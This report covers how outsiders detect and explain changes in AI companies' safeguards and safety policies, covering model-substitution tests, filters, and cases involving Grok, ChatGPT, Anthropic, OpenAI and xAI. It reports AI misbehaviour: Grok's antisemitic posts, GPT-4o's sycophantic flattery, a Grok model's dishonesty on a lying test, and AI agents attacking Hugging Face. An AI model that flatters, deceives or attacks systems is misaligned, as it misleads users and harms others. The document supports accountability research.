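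Tests on downloaded weights can't reveal changes to a company's filters, account rules or app prompts. These tests are most useful for studying changes in training.

### Checking that the same model is answering

A tester who uses a hosted model depends on the provider to run the named model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini notes that Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. A tester who missed the changelog entry could conclude that gemini-3.7-flash had changed when the responses came from a different model.

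The risk is greater with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three of them with the official services and found widespread differences in behavior, as well as evidence that some were not providing the model they advertised. Investigators should therefore buy access from the developer and save any model name returned with each response.

Researchers have also developed cheap ways to detect when a model changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They requested one token in reply and the log probabilities, which are the model's scores for the most likely tokens. These scores vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in changing batches and on different hardware, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests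 and looked for unusually large jumps.

They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models run by hosting companies, so old weights are a reliable baseline only if the tester runs them or trusts the host. They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway service returned the necessary scores. No provider confirmed a change; two didn't reply, and two declined to give details.

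The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the model's output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response. At the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between them, and even a tiny change in its weights can make it favor one. Suitable prompts were easy to find for most of the 131 endpoints in the study.

Neither method shows whether a safeguard changed. New hardware could set off an alarm without affecting refusals, and a retrained weapons filter would leave the answer to "x" the same. Both methods can help decide when to run a more expensive refusal test. If refusals rise but neither method detects a change, a filter outside the model becomes a more likely explanation.

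Other tests compare a suspect service with a trusted one. *KBF* (2026) caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. This partial substitution produces a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give, whereas legitimate changes to settings tend to shift all the answers a little.

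A dishonest provider could also recognize test requests and send only those to the advertised model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. AI Watchman's requests would be easy to recognize, since thousands of them begin with the same three words. Mixing in new requests that resemble ordinary use would make the tests harder to recognize.

### Separating the model from the app and its filters

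The same model can behave differently in an app than through the API. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT itself through the API, so AI Watchman approximates it by counting a page as refused if either the GPT model or the moderation endpoint flags it. This leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt and whatever OpenAI knows about the user's account. AI Watchman also switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so its trend line reflects both the change of model and any changes to the safeguards.

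An API test can still help to explain a change in an app if the company publishes its prompts, because the tester can supply them. Suppose that Larkfield releases a new model with a shorter prompt, and refusals of 200 forgery requests fall from 180 to 150. The tester tries the other two combinations:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 180 | 178 |
| New model | 152 | 150 |

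Switching the prompt changes the number of refusals by two, and switching the model changes it by 28, so Larkfield's retraining is the main cause of the change, even though outsiders can see only the shorter prompt. The experiment works only while both models are available, and it can't account for prompt text that Larkfield hasn't published.

Filters can change independently of both. Facchini found that Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights. The form of a refusal can help identify its source. GPT-5 sometimes returned an error code with the message that OpenAI had "limited access to this content for safety reasons", and DeepSeek returned one that read "Content Exists Risk". Such error codes suggest a filter, whereas a written apology more likely comes from the model. If a Claude app switches from Fable 5 to its weaker fallback model, testers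 should record the switch and not score the answer as Fable 5's.

It also helps to test a company's filter alone when the company offers it separately. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged a biographical text about Joe Biden as violent because it described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. A tester who saw only the combined result might have blamed the GPT model. The endpoint's results for Israel stayed flat while GPT-4.1's refusals rose, so the filter probably didn't cause the rise.

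### Reading the text and the test together

In this table, "no change found" means that the test covered the requests the text is about and was large enough to detect a change of the size that matters.

| Text | Behavior | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The edit may be the cause, but so may a new model or filter released at the same time. Test the old and new prompts on the same model if possible. |
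| Changed | No change found | The company may have changed only its wording or stated policy, moved the rule, or made it unnecessary through training. Report an edited text, not a weaker or stronger safeguard in practice. |
| Unchanged | Changed | Repeat the test first. If the change persists, possible causes include retraining, a filter, unpublished instructions, infrastructure and a substituted model. |
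| Unchanged | No change found | There is no evidence of a change in the subjects tested. Safeguards on other subjects may still have changed. |

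## Working out why a safeguard changed

Comparing texts and testing models can show that a safeguard changed, but not why. If a company deliberately deletes a rule, the investigator wants to know what its staff knew and intended. If a chatbot starts misbehaving after an update, nobody may have intended the result, and the investigator looks for a technical cause.

### Ranking the evidence

For a deliberate change, the evidence runs roughly from strongest to weakest as follows:

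| Evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company's explanation when it makes the change | The company commits itself before it knows how people will react | It may give only the most presentable of several reasons |
| A commit message or review thread | Programmers write it at the time, mainly for colleagues | It may describe the edit and leave out the decision behind it |
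| A later incident report | The company has had time to investigate | The company also knows what its critics have said |
| Staff or court testimony | It can reveal disagreements and abandoned drafts | Each witness saw only part of the decision and may have an interest in the outcome |
| Coincidence in time | It rules out causes that came after the change | Many other things happened in the same week |
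| The wording alone | It shows what the edit permits | Several motives could produce the same sentence |

How much weight each source deserves depends on the case. After an accident, a later incident report usually deserves more weight than the first explanation, because the company may not know the cause at first. Court testimony deserves the most weight if internal documents support it. A company's account is also more believable when it admits something embarrassing than when it makes the company look good.

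Even strong evidence may explain only part of a change. Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 of its safety framework left out the reasons for many smaller edits. Weak evidence becomes more useful when other evidence supports it. Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible a day after the model's release, amid heavy criticism. The timing suggested that the criticism prompted the change, and Anthropic's apology confirmed it. GPT-5's new refusals on abortion coincided with a Texas bill, but no other evidence connects the two.

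### Listing the explanations and testing them

The investigator should write down several explanations before looking for evidence, because the first plausible one tends to shape the search. The list should include dull possibilities, such as a bug or a prompt cleanup. The investigator should then work out what each explanation predicts and look for evidence that only one predicts.

Suppose Larkfield deletes a rule against giving medication doses from its assistant's prompt:

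| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The rule blocked too many harmless questions | The assistant starts giving doses, and Larkfield loosens similar rules |
| Retraining made the rule unnecessary | The new model declines without the rule, but the old model doesn't |
| A filter replaced the rule | The assistant still declines, but with an error code or a standard notice |
| A hospital chain wanted the doses | The rule disappears only from the version Larkfield sells to hospitals |

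All four explanations predict that the sentence will be missing from a prompt, so the investigator needs another test, such as asking the assistant for doses, to choose between them. If it still declines, the first explanation looks unlikely, and the form of the refusal can help distinguish retraining from a filter. If it answers, the investigator can check whether the change reached every product.

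More than one explanation may be true, and the actual reason may not be on the list. If the available evidence doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations, the investigator should report the reason as unknown.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies to other users. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt and responded by publishing its prompts in a code repository.

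Because xAI opened the repository after the incident, outsiders couldn't use it to compare the prompt before and after the change. The posts were public, but the unauthorized edit is known only from xAI's account. In a post he later deleted, xAI's Igor Babuschkin had blamed an earlier prompt change on an employee who made it without asking for confirmation. Willison links to a screenshot of that post. Even if both accounts are accurate, they explain only who made the edits, not why one person could change a public chatbot's instructions without approval.

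By July the repository existed, and it showed an obvious possible cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added an instruction over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". On 10 July, Willison guessed that this line and another about biased media had caused the problem.

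Two days later xAI blamed different text. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the company identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others were instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. Willison found that the first line was absent from the history of xAI's published prompts.

xAI's explanation was that an update to an "upstream code path" had added outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In other words, code that ran before the request reached the model had inserted text that the published file didn't contain.

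| Date in 2025 | Event | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 July | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line | Public repository |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | The update adds outdated instructions | xAI only |
| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic comments, and xAI pauses its replies | Public posts; xAI says the update was live for 16 hours |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Musk's post |
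| 12 July | xAI blames the three lines; Musk blames the underlying model | Their posts |
| 15 July | xAI edits its prompts to fix separate problems in Grok 4 | Public repository and xAI's post |

People reasonably suspected the published line because it concerned the right subject, xAI had just added it, and it was the only relevant edit they could see. But whether xAI published an edit has no bearing on whether that edit caused the behavior. An investigator who treats the visible edit as the cause assumes that the company published everything relevant.

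The timing of Grok's posts could help distinguish the two explanations. If the published line was responsible, the antisemitic replies should have started when that line went live, probably over the weekend. If xAI's account is right, they should have increased sharply after 11 p.m. on 7 July. Counting the replies requires copies saved at the time, because xAI deleted the offensive ones, as Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reports.

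xAI says it found the three lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones affect the behavior. That is a sensible method, but xAI's statement gives no results. Outsiders could add the lines to a prompt for the same model and compare its replies to provocative posts with and without them. This would show whether the lines could produce such behavior, but not whether they were in the bot's prompt on 7 July.

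Musk's comments only partly fit xAI's account. His comment about compliance fits reasonably well, since an instruction to reflect a post's tone would make Grok easier to provoke. But on 12 July he wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had failed because of "too much garbage" in the foundation model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). In its statement, xAI called the root cause "independent of the underlying language model".

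Both could be partly right if the instructions set off the behavior and the model's training determined how far it went. The programmer Ian Bicking made a point similar to Willison's when he doubted that a small prompt edit could push other companies' models into Nazism. Giving the same three lines to several companies' models would test this. If only Grok produced antisemitic replies, xAI's explanation would be incomplete even if every statement about the update were true.

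The Grok 4 fixes of 15 July are better documented. Users had already seen the model search X for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that Grok had looked for the company's or Musk's views because it reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion. The repository shows a new instruction to rely on independent analysis instead. Outsiders had evidence of the searches and the fix, but they relied on xAI's explanation of why Grok searched.

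The public record confirms Grok's antisemitic posts in July, the weekend edit, and the absence of the "not afraid to offend" line from the published prompts. The upstream update, its timing and the ablation results are known only from xAI. The missing line is consistent with xAI's account, but it would also be missing if xAI had blamed the wrong text.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to praise almost anything users told it. It also validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of honesty.)

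| Date in 2025 | Event | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the update | OpenAI |
| 27 April, late evening | OpenAI edits the system prompt | OpenAI, supported by leaked prompts |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the earlier model, which takes about 24 hours | OpenAI |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation | OpenAI's website |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer incident report | OpenAI's website |

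OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin gave the first clue to the cause when he wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. Willison asked for copies of the prompt from before and after the fix, and a prominent collector of leaked prompts had both.

The older prompt told ChatGPT to "match the user’s vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". Together with McLaughlin's post, the comparison seemed to settle the matter, since OpenAI had replaced an instruction that sounded likely to produce flattery with one against it.

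But observers reported that the "vibe" instruction had been in the prompt long before the problem appeared. If it were enough to cause the flattery, users should have noticed earlier. Willison later issued a correction, saying OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase wasn't the cause. The new prompt was a temporary measure while the company restored the previous model.

A safeguard can reduce a problem without reversing its cause. Even if a model's flattery came from training, the company can reduce it in an evening by adding a sentence to the prompt. An investigator who sees only the edit learns what the company could change quickly, which may not be what caused the flattery.

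OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to late on 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its more specific report of 2 May, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Reward signals score the model's responses during part of training, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely.

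OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't give the weights, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose Larkfield's main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total score is a weighted average:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
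|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The honest reply ranks higher with the first set of weights and the flattering reply ranks higher with the second, although neither signal's scores have changed. Several additions that each look harmless when tested separately could likewise change which reply ranks higher when Larkfield combines them.

The incident report deserves some trust because much of it is embarrassing to OpenAI. The company disclosed that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off before launch, and that it released the update anyway because automated tests and a trial with users looked good. Its launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. It also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update and had included too little information in the release notes.

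These admissions make OpenAI's account of the launch decision more believable, but they support its technical explanation less. OpenAI called the explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It also reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but said it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Anyone who writes that user ratings caused the flattery is claiming more than OpenAI did.

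These qualifications still apply even though OpenAI's explanation is the only detailed one available. That doesn't make it more likely to be true, and this may be only because nobody else has the training records. The published line in Grok's prompt was also the leading explanation until xAI offered another.

Outsiders could have tested part of OpenAI's account by running the updated model and its predecessor with each prompt. If the updated model flattered users more than its predecessor did with the same prompt, the prompt edit couldn't be the whole explanation. OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days, so they had little time to do this.

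The public record shows that ChatGPT became more flattering and that OpenAI edited its prompt in response. The observers' reports are also evidence that the "vibe" instruction was not the main cause. OpenAI is the only source for the role of the reward signals, the testers' warnings and the decision to launch.

### Anthropic's security requirement in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, and level 3 (ASL-3) included a standard for preventing the theft of model weights. The company narrowed that standard in version 2.2 of the policy on 14 May. On 22 May it announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

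| Date in 2025 | Event | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| After the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic decides to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model | Anthropic only |
| 31 March | Version 2.1 keeps the broader security requirement | Published policy |
| 14 May | Version 2.2 narrows it | Published policy and redline |
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections | Public announcement |
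| 23 May | Ryan Greenblatt questions the timing | Public post |

The main text of the standard still listed "internal employees" among the potential thieves Anthropic must protect against. The change was in a footnote to those words. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

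Anthropic applied the word "sophisticated" to any insider who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. An engineer with the right permissions would count as sophisticated, however little they knew about stealing data.

The old footnote also linked further protections to preparations for ASL-4, the next level. The new version refers more vaguely to "higher security levels". Anthropic's summaries of the revision don't mention this edit, but a reader would find it by comparing the two footnotes.

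Anthropic described version 2.2 as a "minor revision" on its policy page and gave its reasons in the changelog. At the level of weapons capability that triggered ASL-3, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which it considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (one that works reliably) than from theft. It thought the few employees who might be able to steal the weights didn't change the risk much. For models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

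Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, disputed these reasons in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*. Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees had the relevant access, so the change might not be minor. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so weaker protection against insiders could also help outside attackers. Greenblatt also thought that stolen models could spread widely or speed up AI research at less careful organizations.

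The objection about timing doesn't depend on who is right about those risks. Anthropic's reasons would have applied equally on 31 March, when it published version 2.1 with the old footnote. They may justify the narrower requirement, but they don't explain why Anthropic adopted it six weeks later, just before it had to meet the standard. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new requirement but not the old one, so the company could have been out of compliance before the edit.

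Greenblatt also listed ways Anthropic could have remained compliant. It might have used burdensome temporary measures until the policy changed, or a late security review might have found a problem that Anthropic then contained. Anthropic might also have decided only after 14 May that it couldn't rule out needing ASL-3, although that would have left very little time before the release.

There is also a less suspicious explanation for an edit shortly before the release. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 protections after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it knew whether its next model would need them. Staff turning the standard into more than 100 new controls would have had to read it closely, and might have concluded that one requirement didn't suit the threats they were planning for.

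How much the timing matters depends on how likely it was under the innocent explanation. Suppose Larkfield narrows a security rule in the two weeks before a release. An investigator starts with a 30% suspicion that Larkfield couldn't meet the old rule, and thinks that in that case there was a 90% chance of an edit in those two weeks. The probability that Larkfield couldn't meet the rule, given the timing, is

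0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *q*)

where *q* is the chance of an edit in those weeks if Larkfield could meet the rule. If an innocent edit could come at any time of year, *q* is 2/52 and the suspicion rises to 91%. But if preparing for a release is what makes staff review the rules, *q* might be 60%, and the suspicion rises only to 39%. Treating the sequence as proof of a motive means assuming that *q* is very small.

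Anthropic's security report offers some clues about why the safeguard changed but doesn't establish the reason. Third-party audits of the initial ASL-3 design had produced "important suggestions" for improving the controls, which may or may not have concerned insiders. Anthropic had also begun requiring employees who need the weights to give a justification and get a second person's approval. This protects against some of the people the new footnote excludes. It shows that the company hadn't ignored them, but not that its protection would have met the old standard.

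Responding to Greenblatt's post, one commenter argued that a company often understands a risk better as a decision approaches, so a late change can reflect honest judgment, but acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from biased judgment. Greenblatt replied that policies are useful partly because people can comment on them in advance, and a last-minute edit removes that opportunity. This is a good objection to the process even if Anthropic's motives were sound.

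In a later online discussion, an Anthropic employee said they had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights. The footnote instead refers to people with access to systems that process the weights, which critics thought could include many people at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. The employee had asked around and still wasn't sure why the footnote used that wording, so even testimony from inside a company may not explain why a policy is worded as it is.

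The two policy versions and the redline show exactly what Anthropic changed, and the release date shows the order of events. Anthropic argued that theft by insiders added little risk at this level, and outsiders can judge that argument. Neither Anthropic's explanation nor the public record shows what prompted the edit in those six weeks.

Internal records could probably show which explanation is right. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose the change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees Anthropic. A draft of the change from before the security assessments would support the less suspicious explanation. Greenblatt's would gain support if the records showed that an assessment found Anthropic short of the old standard and that someone then asked to narrow that standard.

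## Using the reconstructed record to hold companies to account

The public record didn't show why Anthropic narrowed its security rule, but Greenblatt could use it to quote both versions and challenge the company's reasons. Reconstructed histories are mostly useful for publicizing changes like this, so that customers, reporters or officials can decide whether to act on them.

The AI Policy Watchtower, run by the nonprofit watchdog The Midas Project, continuously logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones, and cases in which a company seems to have broken its own policy. Zhu presents the silent revision rate as the first systematic measurement of unannounced editing, which the Watchtower had already documented. A log entry is more useful for challenging a particular edit, while a rate is better for comparing companies or periods.

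Journalists bring these findings to more people but have to condense them. After Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer pause development if it believed it wasn't ahead of its competitors. The headline goes further than the article, since Anthropic still has a safety policy. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described the lost commitment as one "to never release catastrophically harmful AI". A reader of only these two accounts couldn't tell whether Anthropic had dropped a promise about developing models or about releasing them. They would need to compare both versions of the policy to find out.

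Researchers who grade companies also depend on the record. A grade applies to one version of a framework, so after a revision it may cover promises the company no longer makes. Zhu therefore asks graders to name the version they scored and to score each new version when it appears. Auditors who read only the current text have a similar problem, because they check the company against a standard that already includes every unannounced change.

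### Findings that drew a response and one that didn't

The fastest correction was to the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic made visible within two days. Critics could point to a specific public passage, and the people affected included Anthropic's customers.

A case that was harder to settle came in February 2026, when The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework and therefore California's AI law, SB 53, which had taken effect the month before. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reaching that level should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating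 associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied this. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report. In its interpretation, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, although the company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

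The Midas Project found this dispute by comparing the framework with the safety report for a specific model. Comparing versions of the framework wouldn't have revealed it, because OpenAI set out its interpretation in a different document. OpenAI answered the allegation publicly, but the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

xAI's limit on dishonesty is a case in which a clear finding led to nothing. In August 2025 the company published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objected that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, but reports no correction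 or penalty. No law at the time required xAI to follow its framework.

xAI removed the numerical limit in June 2026. That revision made 44 material changes, and Zhu found no account of any of them. By then California required large developers to publish a justification for a material modification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and anyone who wanted to would first have to establish that the law covers xAI and that the company hadn't published a justification elsewhere. But this would be a good question for a regulator, since Zhu's files already contain both texts.

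California has gone further against OpenAI, but over an incident rather than an edited document. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The state opened an investigation, served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in November.

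In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The state still has to prove these claims. The cover page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, so a company's safety statements can have legal consequences under laws that weren't written for AI.

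The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even officials who can issue subpoenas may have to rely partly on public material. A claim that a company misled people depends on exactly what the company said and when, and an outsider's dated copies can help establish both.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

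California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both impose duties on companies that revise their frameworks. The five-day deadline and twelve-month assessment in the right-hand column come from Zhu's account of the Code.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models that sign the voluntary Code |
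| What triggers the duty | A "material modification" | Any update |
| What the company must write | The modified framework and a justification | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Deadline | Publish within 30 days | Send to the AI Office within five business days |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every twelve months |

The California law requires companies to publish the new text, but they can take up to a month to do so. If Larkfield, the invented company, narrows a testing rule on 1 June and releases a model on 10 June, it could publish the new rule and its justification on 30 June and still meet the deadline. Outsiders would have judged the release by the old rule for almost three weeks. The law also doesn't define "material modification", as Zhu points out, so Larkfield would be the first to decide whether its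 edit counted.

The section on frameworks doesn't require companies to keep old versions online, so a company can publish a new version and a justification on time, then withdraw the previous text, as Anthropic did with three versions of its compliance framework. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Keeping it would help a regulator with the power to request it, but not an outside investigator.

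SB 53 also requires companies to comply with their own frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI's argument that its wording was ambiguous might be a good defense of what it said about GPT-5.3-Codex. But the exemption covers only statements, so it wouldn't settle whether OpenAI complied with its framework.

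The Attorney General enforces these rules, and Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The public can report critical safety incidents through an official channel, but the law doesn't create one for edited frameworks. Someone who finds a suspicious edit can write to the Attorney General or publish the finding. The law also protects covered employees who report violations to the Attorney General, and they may be able to supply the internal evidence that an outsider lacks.

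Before accusing a company of breaking SB 53, an investigator needs to know which document the law covers. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has created two documents, a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy that isn't legally binding and a vaguer Frontier Compliance Framework that is. If that is right, Anthropic could weaken the scaling policy without having to justify the change under SB 53. The law would still ban it from making misleading statements about either its official framework or how it manages catastrophic risk in general.

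The EU rules are stricter in some ways, since they cover every update and explicitly require a changelog. But companies report mainly to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies need to publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks, and only when this is necessary to reduce risks. The AI Office may therefore have a complete series of dated versions while researchers have to search web archives for them. Zhu notes that the Office could use its files to calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory without any change in the law.

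California has not yet settled how it will apply its rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), lists the level of detail required in companies' frameworks among the choices the state must make early. That choice affects the duty to justify changes, because a company that may promise only to "test models appropriately" can reduce its testing considerably without changing its framework. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules, so California's decision could influence how they apply them.

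### A duty to list every material change

Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing, because a company can explain why it revised a framework without identifying the commitments it changed. Suppose Larkfield used to have outsiders test every model and now has them test only the largest. It could justify the revision by writing, "We have adapted our testing program to new regulations." Under Zhu's proposal, it would have to write something like, "Outside testing previously covered every model and now covers only the largest. This commitment is weaker."

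Under what Zhu calls an enumeration duty, the developer would list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Readers would not have to find the changes themselves, and omissions would be easier to prove. If Larkfield left the testing change off its list, a critic could show the omission with only the two passages and the list.

Zhu says a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but this conflicts with the requirement to say whether a change strengthens or weakens the policy. Anthropic didn't say this for two of the changes marked in the redline that Zhu checked. Zhu also warns that a company could comply in form only, by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the important ones. A redline with a short list of material changes would work better than either alone.

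The EU might not need a new rule. Zhu reads the duty to describe "how and why" a framework changed as allowing broad summaries. But signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could argue that a changelog that omits a weakened commitment doesn't describe how the framework changed. In California, the word "justification" would be harder to interpret as a duty to list changes.

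Companies could reasonably object that the list would be long, since Anthropic's version 3.0 would have needed 86 entries. Matching old promises to new ones in a complete rewrite also takes judgment, but the company's staff can do this better than outsiders because they wrote both versions and know which passages replaced which. Deciding which changes count as material is harder. Regulators could start with Zhu's six dimensions, on which different AI coders mostly agreed. Even a complete list would only reveal that a company had weakened its commitments, not stop it from doing so.

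Zhu also checked whether companies became more open after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In the three earlier revisions with an account, 92 of 153 material changes were unannounced or only partly announced, a strict silent revision rate of 0.60. In the five later ones, the rate was 0.67 (160 of 239). The rate didn't fall immediately after the law took effect, but these figures can't show whether the law affected it.

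With so few revisions, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight revisions, and 16 of them give an average rate at least as low as that of the three earlier ones. Also, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 0.56 to 0.67, while DeepMind's fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, so their habits affect that group's rate whether or not the law changed anything. A better test would follow the same companies through several revisions on each side of the date and compare them with companies the law doesn't cover.

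### Objections to outside scrutiny

Companies have good reasons to keep some safeguards private. Lin and colleagues, who want much more oversight of system prompts, concede that secrecy partly protects products against attack and guards proprietary design. For example, once developers explained how the hidden marker in Claude Code worked, a reseller could have avoided it by changing the text before sending it on.

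The risk of helping attackers is a stronger reason to withhold a safeguard's details than to withhold its existence. An investigator can report that a company checks for certain addresses without listing them, or that it removed a rule on weapons without publishing prompts that exploit the gap. If the details could help someone cause serious harm, the investigator can report them privately to the company first and give it time to respond. The case for withholding is weakest for safety frameworks, since an attacker gains little from learning that a company now reviews its framework once a year instead of twice.

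The most open company is often the easiest to criticize. Anthropic contributed more changes to Zhu's combined rate than any other company, partly because it publishes so many versions and explanations, while xAI contributed none. Ranking companies by the number of documented silent changes would make Anthropic look much worse than a company that published nothing.

Investigators can reduce this unfairness by including the companies they couldn't measure in the same table, with "no account published" where the rate would go. They can also report how many documents they had for each company. Companies would still have an incentive to publish less, because a headline about a weakened promise attracts more attention than an empty cell. That is one reason to prefer legal duties that apply to all large developers.

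Scrutiny may also encourage companies to write vaguer commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company under that pressure could distort its test results or weaken the rule that gives them such serious consequences. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

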